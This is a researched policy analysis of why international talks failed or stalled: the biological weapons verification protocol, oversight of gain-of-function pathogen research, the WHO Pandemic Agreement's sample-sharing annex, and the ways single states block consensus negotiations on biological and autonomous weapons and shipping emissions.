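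Suppose a country has 5,000 relevant facilities and declares 100, and inspectors visit seven of those at random each year, the maximum Tucker gives for the United States. If the country hides a weapons programme at a declared site, inspectors have a 7% chance of visiting that site in a given year, and they may not recognise what they see. If it uses an undeclared site, the random visits will never reach it.

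Random visits were only one part of the system, however, and challenge investigations were meant to cover undeclared sites. Australia replied to Mahley that no verification could be absolute but that the protocol would make cheating harder. Pearson and colleagues argue that states with secret programmes would probably have refused to join, because declarations and follow-up questions would have made exposure more likely. This answers the American charge that the protocol would have given violators a stamp of approval, but it also means that most checks would have taken place in countries that nobody suspected.

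Mahley also complained that visits would put secrets at risk. A competitor can infer how large a market a company expects just from its factory's capacity. Tucker thinks the administration exaggerated this risk, because the host government had to approve each visit and could limit what the visitors saw. Mahley could consistently call the protocol both too weak and too intrusive, because visitors might learn a production method without learning anything about weapons.

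Mahley's complaint that the protocol was weak is harder to defend, because the United States had helped weaken it. Cuba pointed out that the Americans had demanded softer clauses and then cited the protocol's weaknesses as a reason to reject it. Mahley acknowledged that Tóth's text reflected many American positions. He also said that some of the conditions the United States needed for Senate ratification "would theoretically allow abuse" by others.

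### Why the others did not finish without the United States

The remaining delegations had three and a half weeks left and a text that most of them could work from. Rissanen (2001), in *A Turning Point to Nowhere*, reports that they decided within about two weeks not to "do a Kyoto", meaning conclude an agreement without the United States. The consensus rule would have let the Americans block adoption, and the United States also had the world's largest biotechnology industry, so many of the diplomats thought a protocol without it would be meaningless. They also expected that China, Russia and others would then stay out, leaving only the protocol's supporters to inspect one another.

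The United States was therefore a pivotal state in Underdal's sense. If it stayed out, other countries would also have had more reason to do so, since their laboratories and companies would have accepted visits that American competitors avoided. Tóth told the group on 3 August that delegations were ready to negotiate if the United States took part, but feared that continuing without it could be counterproductive.

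The group spent its last weeks on a report about its own work. Delegations agreed on a paragraph stating that the 1994 mandate remained in force, but they disagreed about how to describe the final session. Cuba and Iran wanted to name the United States as the state that had ended the talks, but the Americans refused. Brazil, Chile and Mexico suggested the words "one delegation" instead, and Tóth finally offered a report containing only the paragraph on the mandate. Western countries accepted this, but several members of the Non-Aligned Movement did not. The session ended early on 18 August without a report.

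At the review conference that November, the United States accused Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea of violating the convention. Pearson and colleagues note that the United States had not used the Article V consultation procedure, which Cuba had used in 1997 for a complaint against the United States. Less than two hours before the conference was due to end, the United States proposed terminating the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The other parties refused, and Tóth suspended the conference for a year. In November 2002 the parties settled for yearly meetings on voluntary national measures, such as laws on access to dangerous pathogens. They returned to compliance and verification in a Working Group set up in 2022.

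### Two accounts of the collapse

Ward argues that the 1994 mandate made the talks certain to fail. It let Russia and the Non-Aligned Movement pursue aims that would have damaged the convention, and the consensus rule let them block any protocol until they got their way. Western governments would eventually have had to accept a harmful text or walk away, so in his view the American rejection only made the talks fail sooner.

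Littlewood calls the United States "the principal cause" of the talks' failure. He too says that the text was "not a done deal waiting for U.S. approval", and that China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia used every opportunity to slow the talks and weaken the draft. But he thinks Washington rejected the text because the new administration believed imperfect checks were worse than none, whereas the Clinton administration had been willing to accept them.

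Ward and Littlewood saw different parts of the process. Ward left the delegation in February 2001, a month before Tóth issued his text and before the final sessions. Littlewood attended the official sessions from July 1998 to the end, but Tucker finds that Littlewood learned little in Geneva about what drove decisions in Washington.

The record supports Ward's claim that agreement was not close, but not his claim that the mandate made failure certain. The consensus rule would have let Russia hold out for its definitions, and Iran for an end to export controls, even if the mandate had mentioned neither. The mandate did give these demands more legitimacy, and Russia cited it against Tóth's text in April 2001. But the same governments had to approve the mandate in 1994, so a narrower one would probably have meant no talks. The underlying problem was that some states whose compliance was in doubt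 could veto the means of checking it.

Nobody can know whether those states would have given way. Ward notes that in earlier arms control talks, China and several developing countries had attacked the chair's text, won concessions, and then let it become the basis of a treaty, but he saw broader and more intense opposition this time. Tucker believes that if the United States had supported the protocol, its opponents could not have blocked adoption outright. They had the formal power to block it, so Tucker's view is a judgement about how much isolation they would have tolerated.

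The friendlier statements of July 2001 may not reflect real support for Tóth's text. Delegations expected the United States to reject it, and Rissanen reports a suspicion that some endorsed it because doing so carried no risk. The same doubt applies to November, when China, Iran and Pakistan called for negotiations to resume after resisting the text in the spring.

The evidence supports calling the United States the immediate cause of the collapse. The other difficult states were still bargaining over terms, while the United States rejected any version of the text and offered no replacement at the time. The change of policy does not seem to have been inevitable. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, wrote that it would have "embraced"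 the protocol. She was defending her own record, however, and Ward's description of a divided government suggests the decision would have been harder than she implied.

Tóth's text would have let the parties seek an investigation of an outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk without going through the Security Council. Russia and China were still trying to remove that provision in the spring of 2001. Even with it, the text would not have enabled inspectors to find most hidden programmes.

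## Why is there no binding international rule on research that makes pathogens more dangerous?

No treaty stops a vaccine researcher from making a flu virus more contagious. The Biological Weapons Convention permits work on any pathogen for peaceful purposes. Such experiments are part of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, like altering bacteria to produce insulin. The dispute concerns the small part that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. Governments have so far regulated that part nationally, often through conditions on research grants.

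### The ferret experiments

In 2011, two laboratories made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between mammals. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. They used ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Fouchier's team altered H5N1 and passed it from ferret to ferret, while Kawaoka's combined part of H5N1 with the 2009 pandemic strain. Both teams' viruses could infect a ferret in a neighbouring cage. The ferrets infected this way survived, but their survival is weak evidence of how people would fare.

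The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped pay for both projects. When the teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the US government asked a board of outside advisers to read them. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods. Flu researchers objected that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in poultry. Sharing the details only with selected readers would have required a system for deciding who qualified, and no government or organisation had one. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO), attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured full publication. The US board then approved revised versions of both papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both had appeared in full by June.

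In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days, a pause that ended up lasting a year. They could arrange it quickly because so few laboratories did this work that the leaders of the field could all sign one letter. But the researchers also decided for themselves when to resume.

The Dutch government relied on export law. European rules on exporting dual-use goods also cover technical information, so ministers told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his paper to a journal abroad. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. Erasmus then went to court to establish that he had never needed one. A Dutch court ruled against Erasmus in 2013, and an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question. Export law applies no matter who paid for the research, but the government did not use it here until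 the virus already existed, and by then it could control only who read about the work.

### How American oversight changed

| Date | Measure | What it covered | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Policy on dual-use research | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents and toxins | Required agencies to review projects and reduce risks |
| Oct 2014 | Funding pause | Work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Stopped new federal funding |
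| Dec 2017 | Review framework | Pathogens enhanced in ways that could cause a pandemic | Allowed health department funding after a special review |
| May 2024 | Unified policy | More agents, and all federal funders | Would have replaced the earlier rules in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive order | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" | Suspended funding and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | Policy on high-risk research | The same seven kinds of outcome, with any biological agent | Bans federal funding |

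Accidents helped bring about the 2014 pause. That summer, staff at a government laboratory passed live anthrax to colleagues who thought it was dead, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

The 2017 framework lifted the pause but relied on funding agencies to recognise dangerous projects in advance, and they referred only a handful of projects for special review. NIH did not refer a grant that supported work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. It said in 2021 that the work fell outside the framework's definition because nobody had shown those viruses infected people. In one experiment under the grant, mice infected with a modified virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. Critics called this gain-of-function research, and it was in the ordinary sense of the term, even if NIH had read its own definition correctly.

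President Trump signed the 2025 order a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. By that September, the deadlines for a replacement had passed without one (Reason, 2025). The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it infects, helping it resist drugs or immunity, and recreating an extinct agent. If a project might fall under the ban, a single independent body must first advise on whether it does. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

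The suspension that began in 2025 was still in place in late July, when NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explained the next steps. Paused projects have to wait until the agencies have published guidance and set up the review body. The deadline was 18 October for the body and 17 November for the guidance, although another passage gives agencies until January 2027. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, counted 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so experiments on it are not the ones that most people fear.

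### Does the research prevent pandemics or risk causing one?

Supporters of this research argue that it is safer to learn in a laboratory how a virus could become dangerous than to find out during an outbreak. The ferret experiments showed that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, which some virologists had doubted, and gave health officials mutations to watch for. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* lists predicting viral evolution and developing vaccines among the uses of such research, and reports the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the new limits could hinder outbreak response. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) made much the same argument.

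Critics doubt these benefits. A mutation that makes one strain more transmissible may do nothing in another, and health officials test only a small fraction of the viruses circulating in animals. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, said in 2025 that the research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one by accident. SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

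The two sides disagree widely about how likely an accident is. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used the record of American high-containment laboratories to estimate about a 0.2% chance of an infected worker per laboratory per year. They put the chance that a contagious new flu would then spread widely at 5% to 60%. Multiplied together, these give a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does the work. Under their assumptions about how deadly the virus would be, this meant an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that his staff were vaccinated, had antiviral drugs and worked under much stricter precautions. He calculated that an accident leading to further spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

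Even the lowest of the Lipsitch and Inglesby estimates is more than three million times higher than Fouchier's. He was right that average laboratories are a poor guide to the risk at his own. But his result is too low to believe, because the chance that his calculation left out some way an accident could happen is far greater than one in 33 billion. Nobody has made a comparable estimate of how many deaths the research prevents, so even if everyone agreed on the accident rate, they could not tell whether a ban would save lives.

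### Why governments have not negotiated a ban

A treaty would have to specify which experiments it prohibits, and this has been hard even within the United States government. In 2012, it used a list of seven outcomes to identify which research on 15 agents needed review. Those outcomes now help define a ban that covers all agents. If a researcher adapts a human virus to infect mice in order to test a vaccine, this changes the virus's host range, which is one of the seven outcomes. Whether the ban applies then depends on whether the result could have serious consequences for society. A footnote adds that the value of developing treatments "should be weighed" against the harm. Applying the ban therefore requires a judgement about harms and benefits, which is what the two sides disagree on.

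Lipsitch has long wanted stricter oversight, but 虎嗅网 quoted him as warning that the policy could prove too lenient or too strict in practice. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that some supporters of tighter regulation feared the policy's vague wording would make it harder to follow. A list of named pathogens would be clearer, but it would miss new ones. Negotiators of the biological weapons protocol faced the same choice when Russia wanted to treat a list of agents as complete.

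This research is also dual use, so a ban would face the same inspection problem as the biological weapons protocol. An inspector would need to read notebooks and genetic sequences to tell a dangerous experiment from ordinary virology, and that could reveal unpublished vaccine or biodefence work.

American oversight also depends on federal funding. A university that receives federal life-science grants must report dangerous experiments paid for by others, but a company without such grants is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. Congress would therefore have to extend a ban to private laboratories before the United States could comply with a treaty that prohibited the research outright. The policy also does not cover most purely computational work, including the design of new agents, as long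 as nobody proposes to make them.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, applies to research regardless of who pays for it. It sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations established in China may carry out high- or medium-risk research, and they must obtain approval or register with the authorities to do so. On paper, the law covers the privately funded research that the American policy leaves out. But Chinese officials classify each project, and other governments have little way of knowing how strictly they do it.

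Governments have also resisted outside scrutiny of their laboratories. In July 2021, WHO proposed a second phase of its study into the origins of COVID-19 that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China rejected the plan. In June 2025, WHO's advisory group reported that China had still not supplied the requested information about research and safety conditions at the Wuhan laboratories. The United States turned down visits to its facilities in 2001. The new US policy bans funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", which removes one way for American officials to learn what laboratories there are doing.

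MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the US policy "encourages global cessation" of dangerous gain-of-function research and that the administration called on other governments to adopt similar restrictions. The policy does not propose a negotiation. The United States restricted its own laboratories without waiting for one, which suggests that fear of falling behind is a smaller obstacle here than in AI. A government that thinks this research does more harm than good can make its own people safer by stopping it, even if no other country does. Governments that think the research protects them are harder to persuade, because they see a ban as a loss even if everyone obeys it.

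WHO's 2022 global framework for the responsible use of the life sciences avoids that dispute. It advises governments, research institutions, funders and journals on how to assess and reduce risks, but it is not binding and leaves each country to decide which experiments to allow.

### What the Pandemic Agreement requires of laboratories

Governments had a chance to write a binding rule after COVID-19. WHO members began work on a pandemic treaty in 2021, and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The agreement (WHO, 2025) mentions laboratory safety in several places but does not prohibit or define any kind of experiment.

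Article 4, the main provision, requires each party to have plans for preventing pandemics that cover "laboratory biological risk management", including safety training and the secure transport of samples. This duty is subject to available resources and national law, and the standards are those already set by international and national rules. Article 6 repeats the point for diagnostic laboratories. Under Article 9, the parties should promote faster research, consistent with existing safety and security obligations. A country that allows ferret experiments under its own rules could therefore continue them and comply fully.

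The WHO Pandemic Agreement does not provide for inspectors to check compliance. The parties will report on their own implementation, and a future committee may make recommendations but must be "non-punitive". A dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. Under Article 22, WHO has no power to direct any party's laws or policies. This provision was a response to fears about lockdowns and vaccine mandates, but it would also apply to laboratory rules.

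### Samples in exchange for vaccines

Negotiators bargained hardest over who gets vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing its H5N1 samples with WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members settled that dispute in 2011 with an arrangement that covers only flu viruses with pandemic potential. During COVID-19, rich countries had enough doses for their populations while poor countries received only a fraction of what they needed, according to Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact*.

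Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement sets up a wider exchange, the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to offer WHO 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices.

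The Assembly left the details to an annex, which it expected to consider in May 2026, but on 22 May it extended the talks by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two proposals that negotiators discussed that July. The Africa Group proposed that countries supplying pathogens keep control of the samples and raw data, and that users accept binding obligations early. The European Union proposed building on existing laboratories and databases and offering several forms of access.

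Both plans include binding contracts, but governments disagree about when the duties should start. In December 2025, more than 80 states submitted draft contracts that would tie access to benefit-sharing from the outset. The EU and other industrialised countries feared that such terms would burden researchers who might never sell anything, and drive them to get data elsewhere. Supplying countries are concerned because once a sequence is public, a company can use it without asking, and they have nothing left to bargain with.

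The negotiators had not settled which pathogens the system would cover. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that the September talks ended without consensus, though delegates said positions were converging. The draft defined a pathogen with pandemic potential as one that could spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency, but states were still discussing how to assess that risk and whether to add a list of pathogens.

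The system could also create laboratory risks, because it is meant to move dangerous samples and data to more places faster. Down To Earth reported that scientists and campaigners had warned that the draft annex could increase global risks unless negotiators added strong safety rules. Article 12 already requires the system to follow laws on biosafety, biosecurity and the export of pathogens, but this adds little protection in countries where those laws are weak.

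No state can sign the Pandemic Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. The agreement will then enter into force 30 days after 60 ratifications, which Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, thought could take years. WHO's tobacco convention needed only 40 ratifications and took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would enter into force in early 2029 if the Assembly adopted the annex in May 2027. The United States, the largest public funder of biomedical research, left WHO in January 2026, so it would probably remain outside the agreement.

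Some delegations told Ramakrishnan they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the agreement's architects was worried about losing momentum. In November, governments repeated their commitment to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

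### Can talks begin before governments agree on the content?

Some advocates of an AI treaty argue that governments can start negotiating before they settle the rules. They say countries that share a clear goal can work out definitions, limits and verification during the talks, as they did in a series of nuclear treaties. Nobody knows in advance what a government will concede, so it is too early to say that one would never agree.

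The pandemic talks support part of this. In 2021 governments had agreed on little beyond the need for a treaty, and four years later they had a text. Starting early also narrowed the later dispute, since the negotiators of the annex no longer have to argue about the 20% target. But governments put off the exchange that many poorer countries' support depended on. Because the treaty can't be signed until the annex is agreed, either side can hold up everything else.

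Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that these governments never shared a clear goal, because some wanted to prevent outbreaks, some wanted fairer access to vaccines and others wanted stronger health systems. But the argument is hard to test if any weak treaty can be explained this way afterwards. It is useful to negotiators only if they can judge beforehand whether governments share a clear goal, and in 2021 "preventing pandemics" would have passed as one.

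The debate over gain-of-function research shows how a shared goal can mislead. Fouchier and Bhattacharya both want to prevent pandemics, but Fouchier thinks these experiments help and Bhattacharya thinks they could cause one. Negotiators discussing a ban would therefore reopen the scientific dispute each time they proposed a new definition of the banned research. A shared goal would be more useful if the parties also agreed on which activity creates the danger.

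Governments might get further with a narrower aim, such as reporting accidents. The binding International Health Regulations already require states to notify WHO of events that may become international health emergencies, whatever their source. A new rule could require them to report laboratory escapes and infections before an outbreak begins. States could adopt this rule without agreeing on which experiments are worth the risk, but they would have to let outsiders learn what had gone wrong in their laboratories.

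## How can one state stop a negotiation that runs by consensus?

In many arms control bodies, the consensus rule covers the agenda, the mandate, the timetable and the right to speak, as well as the final text of a treaty. A government can therefore stop a treaty by objecting to something smaller at an earlier stage, without criticising the treaty's aim.

If each of the 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had a 1% chance of objecting to a given decision, and they chose independently, the decision would pass about 15% of the time (0.99 to the power of 189). Real decisions pass more often because most governments let through things they dislike to avoid being blamed as the lone objector. But a procedural objection usually attracts less blame than openly opposing a ban on a weapon.

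At their 2022 review conference, 21 years after the talks on a verification protocol collapsed, the convention's parties created a Working Group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus and had 60 working days over four years. Its mandate covers seven topics, including compliance and verification. The parties also asked it to recommend two new bodies, one to review advances in science and one to help countries use biology peacefully. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the direction of the draft, while Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions.

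### Keeping talks from starting

A state that blocks the agenda or the mandate never has to argue about the content of a treaty. The 65 members of the Conference on Disarmament must agree on a programme of work every year. In 1995 the Conference accepted a mandate to negotiate a treaty ending the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. It set up a negotiating committee in 1998, but the committee met for only a few weeks and was not renewed the following year. China wanted parallel talks on weapons in outer space, the United States refused, and talks on neither subject went ahead.

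In May 2009 the members agreed on a programme that included fissile material negotiations. Pakistan let the programme pass but then objected to the arrangements for carrying it out, and the programme lapsed at the end of the year. Pakistan has resisted negotiations on the 1995 terms ever since, arguing that a ban only on future production would lock in India's advantage in existing stocks. Because each programme lasts only a year, supporters have to win every member's consent again each January.

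### Tying consent to another demand

At the autonomous weapons talks in November 2026, Russia demanded limits on when and how observers could speak. This had nothing to do with weapons, unlike China's demand for talks on an outer space arms treaty. The European Union attends meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) as an observer, and it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia would accept the agendas of two annual CCW meetings only if observers spoke in a single segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". Russia also wanted an assurance that the segment would stop if any party complained.

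Ireland said this would amount to "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States and Panama also objected to the conditions. The two meetings, which were supposed to review rules on mines, booby traps and unexploded munitions, ended without adopting their agendas. The next week Russia also blocked the agenda of the CCW's review conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

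The other parties bypassed the block by talking informally. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia still kept observers out, including the EU. Russia had therefore got much of what it wanted on observers before the parties settled anything about weapons, and it could still veto the final decision.

### Reading the mandate narrowly

By late 2024 the Working Group's two proposed bodies had wide support. Many delegations wanted a Special Conference in 2025, the convention's fiftieth year in force, to adopt them without waiting for the rest of the package. The chair circulated a draft decision on 8 December. On the second-to-last evening of the session, Russia announced an interpretation of the mandate that the plan's supporters did not share, and the plan halted, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

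The mandate says that the group "will make appropriate recommendations" so that the parties can establish each body. This wording leaves open whether the group may send those recommendations before finishing its other topics. Thirty-nine states, mostly European but including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set out their own interpretation in a joint paper.

The paper could not settle the matter, because the group had no court or vote to decide between rival interpretations. Going by past practice, the Special Conference would also have worked by consensus, so Russia could have blocked the two bodies there too. The delegations went back to negotiating a single package, which meant that a state that disliked the text on sanctions or verification could hold up the scientific body even if it did not object to scientific advice.

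### Reopening agreed paragraphs

The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, marked text in his draft green if delegations had agreed it in a formal meeting and yellow if they had agreed it in informal consultations. During the February 2026 session, the share of text marked in either colour rose from about 60% to 75%. Russia called that session a "first reading", according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), although delegations had discussed versions of the draft at the previous session and in three rounds of consultations. Meyer rejected the description, which would have reopened every paragraph if the other delegations had accepted it.

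When the group met in August, Meyer began by asking delegations to confirm the yellow text. They turned most of it green on the first read-through, but delegations objected to the first yellow paragraph and a number of others. Meyer asked several delegations why they had accepted wording in consultations that they could not accept in the formal meeting. He closed the first day early and told everyone to "think about if they want to be serious".

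When a compromise is reopened, governments that made concessions to reach it have less reason to offer more. This happened in a dispute over a set of biosecurity guidelines named after the Chinese city of Tianjin. An earlier draft would have "endorsed" them. China said it could go no further than "acknowledge", but the United States now proposed deleting the sentence, and Iran suggested that the group merely "take note" of the guidelines. India had a similar complaint about a new assistance fund, because the draft had already moved from compulsory to voluntary contributions in search of consensus and other delegations now wanted more changes.

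By the second day, 90.6% of the text was green, but green text is not binding. Delegations accept it *ad referendum*, which here means they accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document. If the document fails, they can abandon every paragraph. This protects governments that make concessions in one place to gain something in another. India, for example, might accept voluntary funding in return for stronger promises of cooperation, and it would not want to be held to voluntary funding if it never got those promises. But the practice also lets a state that holds out over the last few paragraphs put the rest of the text at risk.

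The percentage also measures only how much text is agreed, not how hard the rest will be to settle. Meyer had set aside the disputes over the role of consensus, the powers of the parties' annual meeting and economic sanctions so that the group could keep working on easier passages. Even a fully green draft would not create inspections. The group can only make recommendations to the 2027 review conference, which also works by consensus, and its main recommendation on verification is to set up another working group.

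By the end of the August session, 93.5% of the text was green or yellow. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The final session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. In a video message at the opening, António Guterres urged governments to strengthen the convention, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

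### What the United States wanted on verification

In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. CBW Events did not mention the system in its daily reports on the February and August 2026 sessions.

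The American delegation instead tried to narrow what the next working group could discuss. In February it proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy or convert any they hold. Some delegations also wanted to include Article X, which promises peaceful trade. Others pointed out that the convention contains other prohibitions. In August the United States questioned the use of "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

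These positions do not rule out an AI system. Software might help analysts find discrepancies in laboratory declarations or trade records, and a system with a narrower scope could be easier to build. But however good the software, the parties would still have to agree on what data to hand over and who could act on a warning. Delegations fought over much the same questions in the protocol talks of 1995 to 2001.

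### Contesting money and membership

A state can object to how a new body will be funded, who its members will be or who will chair it without opposing the body itself. In August the United States was the only delegation to speak against letting the assistance fund accept money from donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the EU. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. CBW Events found the American concerns unclear and thought they might reflect a change in US policy.

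The United States was also the only state to refuse a compromise on the wording about fair geographical representation among the scientific experts. Russia used a February discussion about whether large donors could observe the fund's steering group to repeat its objection to observers speaking at meetings. These questions affect who has influence. Recipients may fear that donors will control the fund, and donors may not pay if they have no say in it. But a state that wants delay can also find something new to dispute in almost every line about committees.

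### Running out the clock

After the August session, the Working Group had five of its 60 days left. Meyer had already limited first interventions on a paragraph to three minutes and second ones to two. He also split the disputed issues among small groups that met at the same time. This saved time, but some delegations usually had only one person available and could not follow all the discussions. Time pressure helps a government that would be content with no agreement, but it does not always help the objector, because tight schedules can force final compromises, as CBW Events noted.

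The talks on autonomous weapons have lasted much longer. The parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject, first met informally in 2014, and created a group of government experts that began work in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. They later gave the experts a mandate to formulate elements of an "instrument" by 2026, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

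The negotiators finished their report in September 2026. Most states at the meeting supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post investigation, each brought about ten lawyers to work on the text on the last day, almost twice as many people as other delegations had. The two countries made changes so quickly that smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The deletions included requirements that weapons behave predictably and reliably, and that a person review targets chosen by AI before a strike.

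The November review conference then had to decide whether to start treaty negotiations. Løvold followed the wording of the proposed mandate through the final days:

| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" in square brackets, with weaker alternatives |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly clarifies existing law |
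| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

By 2:00 the supporters had stopped asking for a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the others dropped both. A Brazilian diplomat, in an account cited by Stanciuc, said Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria were among those that softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30.

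The experts will report in 2028, and any proposal they make will again need consensus. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that negotiators considered the deal better than nothing and proof that the UN's disarmament process could still function. The deal kept the talks going, but Russia had reportedly told others that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The supporters' concessions therefore could not have secured a negotiating mandate that night, and at most secured two more years of discussion.

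Two EU diplomats said that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, like Russia, resisted binding rules. Because Russia took the lead, some of these governments may have faced less criticism for their opposition than they would have in a vote. When talks run by consensus, one state can look responsible for an outcome that several others wanted.

### Pressing other states outside the room

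A government that opposes a treaty is in a stronger position if others oppose it too. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States formally approached at least six countries before the September meeting on autonomous weapons to win support for its position on the draft. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the United States wanted consensus. Such lobbying is ordinary diplomacy, and states that favour a treaty do it too.

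At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, no state has a veto, because members can decide by vote. In April 2025 they voted 63 to 16 to approve a draft Net-Zero Framework that combined a marine fuel standard with a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. Adoption in October required a two-thirds majority of the treaty parties present and voting. Days before the meeting, the US secretaries of state, energy and transportation threatened countries that supported the framework with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials.

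On 17 October, Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning the session for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority, and it passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Nobody can tell how many votes the threats changed, since some governments also had doubts about the cost of the framework. But adjournment gave governments under pressure from both the United States and the framework's supporters a way to help stop the framework without voting against it.

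The delay gave opponents time to reopen negotiations on the framework's content. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework was largely intact in early September 2026, despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it. But before the next meeting, a working group ended without an agreed text. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026), several delegations in the group argued that the part of the treaty they were amending could not contain compulsory payments.

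The IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for the adjourned session and a possible vote. On 30 November it gave the day to its regular environment committee instead, and this decision ruled out adoption before 2027. Governments reopened key provisions that week, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026). They also approved an outline that Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) considered weaker than the original.

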